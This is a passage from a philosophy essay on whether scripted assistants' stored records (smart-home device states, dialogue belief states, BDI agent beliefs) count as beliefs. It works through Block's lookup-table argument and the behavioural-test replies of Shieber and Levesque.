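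Searle also held that simulating a thing doesn't produce it, just as a computer model of rainstorms in London leaves nobody wet. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as biological machines, but he believed that a thinking machine needs causal powers like those of a brain, and that running a program doesn't supply them. The comparison works only if belief resembles rain. Functionalists think belief is more like addition, because a simulated addition really does give the sum. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, wrote in 2001 that the overwhelming majority still considered the argument wrong, although they disagreed about where the mistake was.

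Even if Searle is right, his argument does little to distinguish one kind of program from another. In that room, he could have followed Weizenbaum's DOCTOR script or, over several thousand lifetimes, worked through a language model's arithmetic by hand. He would not understand the characters in either case. The argument rules out beliefs for any system with no basis for them other than its program, so it gives us no reason to treat scripted systems differently.

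### From one response to many

A cockroach runs when it feels a sudden puff of air, which in nature is often the first sign of an attacking toad. Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), calls this a detection system, in which a single cue in the environment triggers a particular response. Such a system is fast, needs little processing, and works as long as the cue is reliable. It is also easy to fool, because any similar puff of air will make the cockroach run.

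Some animals track what matters to them by several cues at once. A bird that recognises a hawk by its shape, its movement and the alarm calls of other birds will still recognise one when it can't hear the calls. Sterelny calls this robust tracking. It gives the animal better information, but the animal might still use that information for only one thing, such as diving for cover.

The further change is in how representations guide action. Sterelny calls a representation decoupled when it tracks some feature of the world without having the function of driving any particular behaviour. How the animal uses it depends on the animal's other representations and current wants. Evans had made a similar point in 1981 by comparing a rat with a person. A rat that falls ill after eating a food will avoid that food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she could also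 warn a friend, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny amounts to build up resistance. Evans thought that a belief must be able to serve many projects in this way, and that its effect on each must depend on other beliefs.

Both changes come in degrees. A system can use more or fewer cues, and it can put a piece of information to more or fewer uses. The plain thermostat is at the low end of both, with one measurement and one switch. The eye, ear and geography that Dennett adds give it more ways to find out that the room is cold, and buying fuel and checking the weather stripping give it more ways to respond.

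Philosophers who disagree about what belief is can still use this scale. For Dennett, a system higher up has more behaviour to predict from the intentional stance, and for Bennett, it shows more behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. Schwitzgebel would find more of the pattern that goes with a belief. Stich's isolated states are low on the scale because they lead to so few conclusions, even when the measurements behind them are intricate. Dretske and Millikan can add that selection or learning must have given the flexible state its function. Stich already thought that a state represents something to the extent that it resembles the corresponding belief in its causes or effects, and he set no minimum.

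These philosophers would set different thresholds for belief, if they set one at all, and people who now propose criteria for belief in language models face the same choice. Davidson and Searle are harder to fit in, because a system could draw on many sources of information about the rain and use it for many purposes without meeting their criteria. Davidson would still ask whether the system had the concept of being mistaken, and Searle would ask what it was made of.

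## Do the records a scripted assistant keeps amount to beliefs?

ELIZA is a poor guide to whether scripts in general contain anything that could be a belief. Its memory held a few counters and a queue of reworded sentences, and no part of the program used those sentences because of what they were about. A smart speaker's software, by contrast, may have an entry for every lamp, lock and plug in the house, which the rest of the program checks to determine the device's current state. If such an entry can also be wrong, it is a representation, and the claim that scripts contain no representations is false.

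### The lamp that is no longer on

Suppose Ann asks her speaker to turn on the lamp, and the lamp's entry changes to ON. Later her son switches the lamp off by hand. Amazon instructs the companies that connect devices to Alexa to report every change within three seconds, including changes made by hand, but warns that an offline device may fail to do so. If that happens, the entry stays ON even though the lamp is off.

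Some devices can't report their state. Home Assistant is a program people install to run their own homes, and its *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) sorts devices by how the program learns their state. The program checks some devices at intervals and receives messages from others. With the rest, it can only send a command and assume that the command worked, and it can flag the entry as an assumption. In the forum thread *Disabled assumed state*, an owner describes turning off a lamp of this kind through Home Assistant and turning it back on with its own remote. When he then told Home Assistant to turn off all the lights in that area, it skipped the lamp. He wrote that the program "thinks it is still on", though he must have meant "off".

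Ann's entry is arguably out of date rather than mistaken, because it carries a time. Amazon's *Reportable State Properties* defines one field for when the device recorded the value and another for how long ago the value was last confirmed. Read with its time, the entry records that the lamp was on at four o'clock, which stays true whatever Ann's son does at five.

The software mostly uses the entry to determine how things are now, rather than as a record of the past, so this defence fails. Millikan advised looking at whatever uses a state to work out what the state represents. A routine that turns off any lamp that is on works only if the entry matches the lamp at that moment. So the entry represents the lamp's present state, and it is wrong. The defence would succeed only if some part of the program took the recorded time into account, for instance by ignoring any value more than an hour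 old.

It can be less clear what the entry is wrong about. Suppose the lamp is an ordinary lamp in a smart plug that Ann has named "lamp", and her son turns it off at the switch on the cord. The plug is still supplying power and correctly reports ON. Its makers designed the report to indicate the plug's state, but Ann and her routines use it as a sign of whether the lamp is on. Dretske found the same difficulty with his magnetic bacteria, and nothing in the program's code settles whether the entry is about the plug or the lamp.

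Amazon checks Alexa's records against incoming reports rather than against the actual state of a device such as a lamp. *Best Practices to Accurately Send State and Change Reports* (Babeau, 2021) describes an accuracy score that compares each new state report with the last value Alexa had stored, and asks developers to keep the score at 98 per cent or more. A company may answer Alexa's request with its own stored value, so the two records can match even when both are out of date.

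A wrong entry can have quite a few effects:

- Alexa may give a false answer when somebody asks about the device.
- The phone app and the screen of an Echo Hub may show the wrong state.
- A routine that checks the device before it runs may run when it shouldn't, or not run when it should.
- Features that act without a request may misfire. Babeau's example is a user who says "Alexa, goodnight" with the front door unlocked, whereupon Alexa locks it. If the entry wrongly says LOCKED, the door may stay open all night.

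The lamp entry has several uses, while a thermostat's state has only one effect, so the entry is higher on Sterelny's scale of flexible use. But someone had to set up each of those uses in advance. If Ann believes that the lamp is on, she may conclude that her son is home, worry about the bill, or tell a neighbour not to bother checking the house. The entry leads to none of these unless someone writes a rule for each one.

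Correction works the same way. The help page *optimistic updates* describes software that shows a lamp as on the moment the user presses the button, then changes the display back if the hub hasn't confirmed the command within 30 seconds. The software is revising for lack of evidence, but by a fixed rule. In the forum thread *Classifying the Internet of Things*, a user suggested working out whether a lamp is on from the time of day and a light sensor. That would give the program several cues to one fact, as Sterelny's robust tracking requires, though again a person would have to choose the cues. Home Assistant's *Set light power tracked state* documents a command that lets an owner overwrite the record. Ann's son can't overwrite her belief that way, because he has to tell her that he turned the lamp off and she has to believe him.

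### A probability for "seven"

The lamp entry holds one value and no measure of doubt, but speech recognition is too unreliable for that. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts recognisers' word error rate at 15 to 30 per cent in many public places and cars. A program that commits to one interpretation therefore needs special routines for backing out of it. The paper reviews systems that instead keep a probability for every state the conversation might be in, including everything the user might want, and calls this set of probabilities a "belief state".

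The name of the framework, a partially observable Markov decision process, describes its parts. The program can't observe what the user wants, only what the recogniser reports. Each state depends only on the state before it and the program's last action. The program chooses actions, and a scoring rule set by its designers gives it rewards or penalties. After each new report, it updates the probability of each state like this:

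new b(s′) = η × P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

For a simple request, s is what the user wanted before, s′ is what she wants now, a is the program's last action, and o is the new report. The sum gives the probability of s′ before the report, allowing for the chance that she changed her mind. P(o | s′, a) is how likely the report would be if she wanted s′. η is one divided by the total over all possible values of s′, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

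Suppose a user asks for an alarm in a noisy kitchen, and the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.6 to "seven" and 0.4 to "eleven". The program asks, "Is that to get up for work?" and the user answers "yes". The probability of this reply is 0.9 if she meant seven and 0.2 if she meant eleven. If she hasn't changed her mind, the sum leaves the old probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

- For seven, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
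- For eleven, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
- The total is 0.62, so the new probability of seven is 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, and that of eleven is about 0.13.

The program then chooses an action using the probabilities of all the possibilities, not just the most likely one. Suppose the penalty is five points for a wrong alarm and one point for asking a question. Before the question, setting the alarm for seven would have carried an average penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Asking adds one point and leaves a 0.14 chance of error (0.08 that she means eleven but says yes, plus 0.06 that she means seven but doesn't say yes), which adds another 0.14 × 5 = 0.7. The total is 1.7 points, so the program should ask. After she says yes, the average penalty for setting the alarm is only about 0.65 points, less than the one point for another question. But if the penalty for a wrong alarm had been just two points, the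 program should have set it without asking. The same probabilities lead to different actions when the penalties change, much as a person's belief leads to different actions when she wants different things.

The approach has had some practical success. In 2010, researchers tested several systems on a telephone line that gave bus information in Pittsburgh. Young and colleagues report that a hand-coded system did slightly better when speech recognition was good, while two systems with belief states held up better when it was poor. McCarthy would count that as evidence that the term is useful.

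A belief state can meet a limited version of Evans's generality constraint. Realistic conversations may have more than ten billion possible states, so engineers often split the user's goal into separate parts. In a tourist-information system that Young and colleagues describe, the parts include a type of place (hotel, restaurant or bar) and an area. If the system can represent that the user wants a hotel in the north and a bar in the centre, it can also represent that she wants a bar in the north.

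The alarm program can only recombine what its designers listed. It assigns no probability to "when the rain stops", and no amount of evidence will change that. Its probability of 0.87 for seven o'clock also doesn't lead to any conclusion outside the request, such as that the user has a job. Once the alarm is set, the program can throw the probabilities away.

On Dretske's account, this record has a better chance than the lamp entry of counting as a belief. Developers can write the rule that turns probabilities into actions or let the program learn it by trial and error from the rewards. A program that learns the rule is a borderline case of a scripted one, since people fix the list of possible actions and training determines which it takes. The probabilities then come to control its actions because of what they indicate, which is roughly what Dretske required of a belief. However, Young and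 colleagues explain that developers usually need simulated users for this training, because too few real ones will help. It isn't obvious that a speaker in somebody's kitchen has learned anything if its software was trained elsewhere and then copied onto it.

Davidson's standard would be harder to meet, because it requires the program to have the thought that something it took to be true was false. The total in the calculation, 0.62, is also the probability that the program gave to the reply before hearing it. An engineer could easily build a surprise detector that flags replies with very low totals, but registering a low total isn't the same as having that thought.

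### Software with a component called "beliefs"

Some programmers have gone further and named parts of their software after mental states. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions. In their air-traffic control example, only some aircraft report the wind, and only at their own locations, so no single measurement covers the whole airspace. The program needs a component that stores the information gathered so far and is updated after each measurement. Rao and Georgeff call this component the system's beliefs, whether it is a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The desires are the program's objectives, and the intentions are its currently chosen course of action. They preferred "beliefs" to "knowledge" because the contents can be wrong, for example when a sensor is less accurate than the programmers assumed.

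The name a programmer gives a record doesn't show whether the record is a belief. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics, and thought programmers should instead use a name like G0034 and then try to convince people that G0034 understands something. If we rename Rao and Georgeff's component G0034, the program will still land the same aircraft in the same order. Likewise, Amazon's name for the lamp entry, "powerState", doesn't show that the entry isn't a belief.

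Even storing a sentence doesn't settle whether a program believes it. A program might store "The wind is from the north" but direct every aircraft as if the wind were from the south. McCarthy hoped that when a program stores sentences and reasons from them, his standards for ascribing beliefs would pick out those sentences. He admitted that it would be embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs met the standards as well or better.

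G0034 nevertheless does some of what a belief does. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty small programs at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for shared tasks. The program that ordered the landings chose a sequence and kept to it until, according to its beliefs, every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time. It did not start again if the wind changed but all the landing times were still achievable. So its beliefs helped determine when it should give up a plan, as well as which plan to follow.

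G0034 cannot infer one belief from another. To keep the system fast, Rao and Georgeff let it store only simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". It could store that the wind at a certain point is westerly, but not that the wind is either westerly or southerly, or that a flight will be late if the wind strengthens. Information about what to do goes into plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a list of steps. Rao and Georgeff call plans a special form of belief, but a plan leads from a situation to some steps, not from one fact to another. A stored fact affects what the program does only if a plan, or some other part of the code, refers to it.

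### What each account says about the three records

The table applies the accounts of belief to Ann's lamp entry, the alarm program's probabilities, and the facts stored by an air-traffic program.

| Account | Lamp entry | Dialogue probabilities | Air-traffic "beliefs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Yes. It helps an owner find out why a lamp was skipped. | Yes. They change sensibly with evidence and serve a goal. | Yes, if the program acts as the stored facts suggest. |
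| Dennett | Barely. We can predict nearly as well from the design. | More so. We can predict when it will ask again without doing the sums. | More so. We can predict when it will drop a plan. |
| Schwitzgebel | A very poor match. It has a few prepared effects and no feelings. | A poor match. The tendencies concern one request. | A poor match, though with more tendencies to act. |
| Stich's test of inference | No. It leads only where somebody wrote a rule. | No. They affect only the current conversation. | No. Many plans can use a fact, but facts don't combine freely. |
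| Dretske | No. It is a representation borrowed from its makers. | Perhaps, if the program learned how to act on them. | No. People wrote the plans. |
| Davidson | No. It has no concept of a mistake. | No. Uncertainty is not that concept. | No, for the same reason as the lamp entry. |
| Searle | No. Running a program isn't enough. | No, for the same reason. | No, for the same reason. |

Stich's row is the most useful one for scripted assistants, because it concerns a difference that engineers could change. His subdoxastic states are cut off from general reasoning, whereas a scripted assistant has no general reasoning for the lamp entry to be cut off from. If the same entry were given to a language model, the model might use it in answers and plans that nobody had prepared. The entry would be unchanged, so whether it could serve as a belief would depend on the rest of the system.

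### The alarm and the weather

Ann's speaker has a record that her alarm is set for seven. Anyone with access to the list of alarms can check this claim, and it doesn't depend on any theory of belief.

In one way the alarm entry is less like a belief than the lamp entry is. The lamp can be on or off regardless of its entry, but the alarm is set because its entry exists. If the recogniser had mistaken the time for "eleven", the entry would be 11:00 and the alarm would be set for eleven. The entry wouldn't match what Ann wanted, but it wouldn't be false about the alarm. It works more like an item on a shopping list than a record of what was bought. A copy of the alarm list on Ann's phone is more like a record, because it could show an alarm that the speaker had lost.

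The claim that the assistant believes what it says about the weather is much stronger. The assistant would need a state that represents the weather, its sentence would have to express that state, and the state would have to meet whatever further conditions belief requires. When a scripted speaker announces "It is raining", it has a code for rain from the weather service, at least until it has filled in the template. But the code need not affect anything else the speaker does. If Ann next asks whether the washing will dry, she will get the reply for some other intent or an apology.

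One of McCarthy's standards is that a machine's assertions should count among its beliefs unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying. By that standard alone, the speaker believes that it is raining. But if a developer added "and I love the rain" to the template, the speaker would also believe that it loves the rain. McCarthy could reject that addition because he preferred small sets of beliefs, and a love of rain would explain nothing except the sentence. If the weather code also affects nothing except the sentence, there is hardly more reason to ascribe the belief that it is raining. The speaker would have a stronger claim to that belief if its weather record also kept the garden sprinkler off, closed the skylight and changed its answer about the washing, and what it said aloud would then be a small part of the evidence.

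## Can behaviour alone settle the question?

Suppose the makers of a smart speaker kept adding ways for it to use its weather record until it behaved in every possible situation just like a person who believes that it is raining. Some philosophers would say that this behaviour settles whether the speaker believes it is raining. Ned Block disagreed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent, because they process information differently. He called this view psychologism.

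### A machine that stores every conversation

Block started from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first improved the test so that his objection would not depend on flaws a defender could fix.

One fault of the Turing test is that its result depends on the judge. A sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style, and a gullible one might pass a stupid machine. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his scripted chatbot, ELIZA, in private. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that we could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's opinion.

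A machine might also get through one conversation by luck, so it matters how it would have replied to other remarks. And an intelligent being might not show its intelligence because it is paralysed or thinks it safer to look stupid. To allow for both points, Block revised the proposal so that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

He then described a machine that has this capacity:

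1. Take every sequence of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite.
2. Keep only the sequences that read as a conversation in which the second party always replies sensibly. A large team of programmers could in principle pick these out. To keep the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
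3. Record these sequences on tape. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the sequences that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
4. When the user answers, the machine finds the sequences that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

A tidier version stores a tree, with one reply to each opening remark, one to each remark that could come next, and so on. Either version is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible history of the conversation with a reply. The machine replies sensibly whatever the user types, but in Block's judgement it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation.

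Block concluded that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, which also depends partly on internal processing. His argument excludes only one kind of processing, and it allows for intelligent beings that work differently from us. He thought that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent because their minds were organised differently.

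### From intelligence to belief

Block used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. He regarded belief as an easier case, because older objections had already defeated the attempt to define each belief by the behaviour that goes with it. People who believe it is raining may act differently depending on their desires and other beliefs, so no particular behaviour defines that belief.

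That objection leaves open whether a person's behaviour as a whole could settle her beliefs and desires as a whole, which is roughly what Dennett and McCarthy proposed. Block's machine counts against their view only if it has no beliefs. Block says in a note that it has no mental states at all, but this doesn't follow from its lack of intelligence. He suggests that intelligence may consist in having beliefs and desires that change one another in certain ways. If so, a system could have beliefs and still lack intelligence because its beliefs don't change in those ways.

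To extend the argument to belief, we need a premise about what a belief is. The most natural one is that a belief is a single state that helps to produce many different replies and actions. Suppose the user types that it is raining, then asks whether to take an umbrella, whether the washing will dry, and whether the cricket will go ahead. A person would answer all three questions from one state. The machine uses three separate entries, which agree only because the programmers made them agree. If someone rewrote one entry so that the machine said the washing would dry, its other replies would stay the same. Ann's lamp entry is more like a belief in this respect, because changing it alters everything that draws on it.

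Once the user has mentioned rain, every later reply on that branch of the tree takes rain into account, so the machine's position in the tree carries that information. A defender of the machine could cite this as a sign of belief. But the tree has a different position for every wording of the remark and every conversation that could have led up to it. Nothing in the machine groups together the positions at which rain has come up, and no part of a position stands for rain.

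Given this premise, functionalists should deny that the machine has beliefs, and so should anyone who accepts Stich's test of inference or Evans's generality constraint. Dretske would deny it because people wrote the entries and the machine learned nothing. Dennett's account is harder to reconcile with this verdict, because we could predict the machine's replies from the intentional stance as well as we predict Aunt Bertha's. He would have to count the machine as a believer or add a condition to his account.

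People also show their beliefs in what they do, so the argument has to cover action as well as talk. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Because there are only finitely many such pictures, there are only finitely many series of them in a given time, and programmers could in principle list every series and pair it with a movement. A robot built this way would use only a longer table to pick up an umbrella when its cameras showed rain.

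### Does its behaviour give the machine away?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He thinks the example even supports a version of behaviourism, and he shares Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

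The machine as first described has gaps in its behaviour. If the programmers finished the tape last year, the machine can't discuss this morning's news or the rain outside the window. It also can't reply once the hour is over. Block answered both points. The programmers could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who is intelligent even though he has heard no news for twenty-five years. They could also make a table for any fixed length of conversation, and people can't keep replying forever either, because they die.

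A larger table can therefore close each gap without changing how the machine works. This counts against Ben-Yami's diagnosis. If the machine's only fault were a gap in its behaviour, closing the gap should make the machine intelligent, but few people would say that enlarging the table does that.

Ben-Yami's side could answer that some gap always remains, because every table is finite, whereas a person could have gone on if she had lived longer and had more memory. Block readily accepted this. But to explain what the person could have done, we have to distinguish her memory from her mechanisms for understanding language, and that distinction again concerns internal processing.

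Another objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's answer against the first. When we learn this, we stop thinking of him as a genius without changing what we mean by the word. The story shows that we discount a performance that only copies someone else's, but not that inner workings matter when all possible behaviour is the same, because Jones could no longer play brilliantly if one of the grandmasters left.

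Block credited the tape machine's cleverness to its programmers, but he did not think the same of every machine. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have theirs even though their parents worked hard to produce it. He thought the tape machine was unintelligent because its processing was elementary, whatever its history. It would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. Dretske and Millikan, who hold that a state's history helps determine what it represents, would describe the case differently.

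### The size of the table

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block did the calculation himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He guessed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

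Far more modest assumptions lead to the same result. Suppose the user has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. The tree needs 1,000 entries for the first turn, 1,000 × 1,000 for the second, and so on. With b possible remarks at each turn and n turns, the last turn needs bⁿ entries. For thirty turns, that is

1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries.

All the earlier turns together add only about a tenth of one per cent.

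Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits (yes-or-no digits), or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information. Thirty turns would therefore fill the universe even if each reply took up only one bit, and forty turns would reach the larger limit. The robot's table would exceed both limits with a single image, because a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

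Scripted assistants avoid this explosion by treating many phrasings of a request as one intent and mostly ignoring what the user said earlier. A skill with fifty intents needs fifty prepared responses if it ignores the past. If each reply depended on a whole history of thirty requests, the skill would need 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Both shortcuts can show up in an assistant's behaviour, in what it can't do and what it doesn't take into account.

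Block replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. He was attacking a proposal about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample, however impractical, refutes such a claim. He added that the machine might even be physically possible, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can hold any amount of information in a small space. Shieber says physics now excludes this. The holographic bound limits the information in a region according to its surface area, no matter how finely its contents divide.

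Block's other suggestions were more practical. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also have the machine imitate an ordinary person, who misreads questions, gets bored and rambles. Or they could combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. The size calculation doesn't rule out that last machine, which is a much more realistic alternative to a system with beliefs than the full table is.

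Dennett, who commented on an early version of the paper in 1978, proposed adding a condition, so that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the condition is about internal processing. He also found the condition unclear. If the system only has to postpone the explosion, some version of his table might do so for long enough to pass a reasonable test, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human brains might not qualify.

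### What a minute of questions can show

Shieber accepts a condition of this kind, and he agrees with Block that passing a Turing test doesn't logically imply intelligence. Unlike Block, he argues that behaviour can show that a system meets the condition, if we accept a tiny, calculable chance of error.

He takes the idea from computer science, where an interactive proof is a procedure in which one party asks questions, chosen partly at random, until she is satisfied that the other party's claim is true. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria secretly picks one network, jumbles its dots, and asks Peter which one it was. He can work out the answer if the networks differ, but he has to guess if they are the same, because the jumbled copy could have come from either. A guesser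 has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row.

A tester can question a talking machine in the same spirit. Shieber compares the method to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Now suppose a tester picks k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine would score so well if it could manage only half of all possible conversations is less than

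e^(−k/16).

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. In this way the tester learns about remarks she never made.

By this calculation, a short conversation is enough to expose a machine that relies on memory alone. To do well on a random sample of conversations, such a machine must have stored replies to a large fraction of all possible ones, and their number doubles with every extra bit of length. Shieber deliberately overestimated the storage capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits. About 670 doublings would exceed that figure, and English carries roughly one bit per character, so a conversation of 670 characters is long enough. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the tester would still need only about 800 words.

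Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), accounts for signal travel time, which further shortens the longest Turing test a machine could pass using memorized responses. A machine that has to answer promptly can't look up responses stored too far away. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds.

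The calculation assumes that the tester draws conversations at random from all possible ones, which no human tester does. People say "good morning" and "what's the weather like" far more often than most other things, so a tester who asks the usual questions is more likely than the formula suggests to be fooled by a table of the most common exchanges. Shieber notes that a tester could lower the chance of error by choosing each question in light of earlier replies.

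He also points out that the evidence convinces only the person who chose the questions. Someone who reads a transcript, or watches a company demonstrate its assistant, can't tell whether the questioner kept to subjects that the machine's makers had prepared.

Even being free to ask anything doesn't help a tester who is mistaken about what she is testing. Shieber wrote a six-line program that could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the chess moves. A smart speaker that forwarded difficult questions to a person in a call centre would also do well, because the answers would come from a person, and the tester would learn nothing from them about what the speaker itself believed.

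### An impossible book and a short one

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replies to Searle's Chinese room by replacing conversation with arithmetic. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back each total.

With Levesque's Book A, a person can give the right total for any list of twenty numbers of up to ten digits, but he is only looking it up. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on, and after the twentieth he copies out the answer printed there. Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If a partial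 copy held 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the limit of what engineers could build, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table, which gives a two-digit answer for any pair of digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left. Suppose a column contains 7, 8 and 6. The table gives 15 for 7 and 8, then 11 for the 5 of that answer and the 6. The person combines the two leading 1s to get 2, so the column comes to 21. He writes down the 1 and carries the 2 to the next column.

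Levesque claims that someone who has learned Book B really is adding, though both books give the same answer to every one of the 10²⁰⁰ lists. Book B's smaller store is only part of the difference, because he also counts as addition a procedure that looks up the sum of any two ten-digit numbers in a store of 10²⁰ answers and then combines the results. His reason is that this procedure treats each ten-digit number as a single enormous digit. He gives more weight to generality, since an extra page or so would adapt Book B to lists of any length, while Book A could never be made general.

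He concludes that any book that could exist and give the right totals would teach its user to add. Conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers, so he thinks it even less likely that anyone could fake it.

The conclusion about addition is convincing, but extending it to conversation is only an analogy. Taking numbers apart, combining the pieces and reaching the right total is more or less what we mean by adding, so someone who does this can hardly be faking it. Belief is easier to fake. Levesque says that the person with Book B may never have heard of addition and may not realise that he is working with numbers, so he could add without believing that 7 and 8 make 15.

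### The thousandth press

Shieber found an earlier sketch of Block's machine in a 1956 collection of papers on automata, edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, the same McCarthy who later ascribed beliefs to thermostats. The editors observed that a machine with a complete dictionary of stored responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our usual idea of it. The collection also contained Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", which sets a formal limit on what anyone can learn about a machine from outside.

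Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from its present state to another, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but can't look inside the machine. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment would tell the two apart.

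Imagine two devices with one button each. The first says "yes" at every press. The second counts the presses and says "yes" every time except the thousandth, when it says "no". An experimenter who stops after 999 presses cannot tell which device she has. If she continues to the ten-thousandth press, she still cannot rule out a third device that changes its answer at the next one.

The experimenter can reach a firm answer only if she knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines have at most n states each, and she can restart them as often as she likes, trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs will reveal any difference between them. The counting device needs 1,001 states, one for each count from 0 to 999 and one for all later counts. If she knows that neither device has more than 1,001 states, she can stop after 2,001 presses.

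This guarantee is of little practical use with computers, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Ten bits are enough to count a thousand presses. A kilobyte of memory, far less than any smart speaker has, can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, and nobody could finish an experiment that long.

Sampling would not reliably catch the counting device either. If the tester restarts it before each trial and presses the button a hundred times, she will never hear "no". Shieber's method supports a conclusion about most, but not all, conversations of the length the tester sampled.

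Moore's limit also differs from Block's. Moore's limit concerns predicting what a machine will do next. Block's would remain even if an experimenter knew everything that two machines would ever do and found no difference between them, because one could still be using Book A and the other Book B.

### Proof and evidence

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) restates Block's argument for present-day systems and says that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorised a lookup table. This is true only if "distinguish" means "prove as a matter of logic". Behaviour can distinguish them in the usual scientific sense, because any table that could exist would be too small to cover every possible conversation, and a few minutes of freely chosen questions would almost certainly expose it. People need no more evidence than this to conclude that a friend hasn't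 memorised her half of a conversation.

Block and Shieber can therefore both be right. Whether a system is intelligent or has a belief may depend on what happens inside it, but its behaviour can still be very good evidence of what happens there.

However, ruling out the table doesn't show that a system has beliefs. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and he leaves room for other objections to the Turing test. A pocket calculator can answer far more questions than it could store answers to, so it isn't a table, but few people would say it has beliefs about numbers. Every scripted assistant fits in an ordinary computer, so none of them was ever a table of all possible conversations, and we can't use the size calculation to decide whether a weather code or a lamp entry is a belief. A language model is also far too small to contain the full table, though it may have memorised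 many common exchanges.

Block also described machines that would avoid the explosion. A computer might imitate a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It would solve the same equations repeatedly, so a year's conversation might need no more apparatus than an hour's. Block thought that such a machine would only be calculating particle paths, not thinking, and he suggested something similar about a machine that calculated the states of her nerve cells. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that these remarks went too far. One could object that a sufficiently detailed imitation of a person's thinking, with states that affect one another as hers do, has a much better claim to beliefs than a list of replies does.

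Evidence from behaviour may also be weaker for a machine than for a person. As Konigsberg points out, when somebody says she is in pain, we don't rely on her words alone. We also know that she has a nervous system, learned as a child what pain is, and belongs to a species for which pain is useful. Something similar holds for belief. If Ann says that it is raining, we already know that she has beliefs, and we need her words only to learn what she believes in this case. If a voice assistant says the same sentence, its words would have to be evidence both that it has beliefs and that it has this one.

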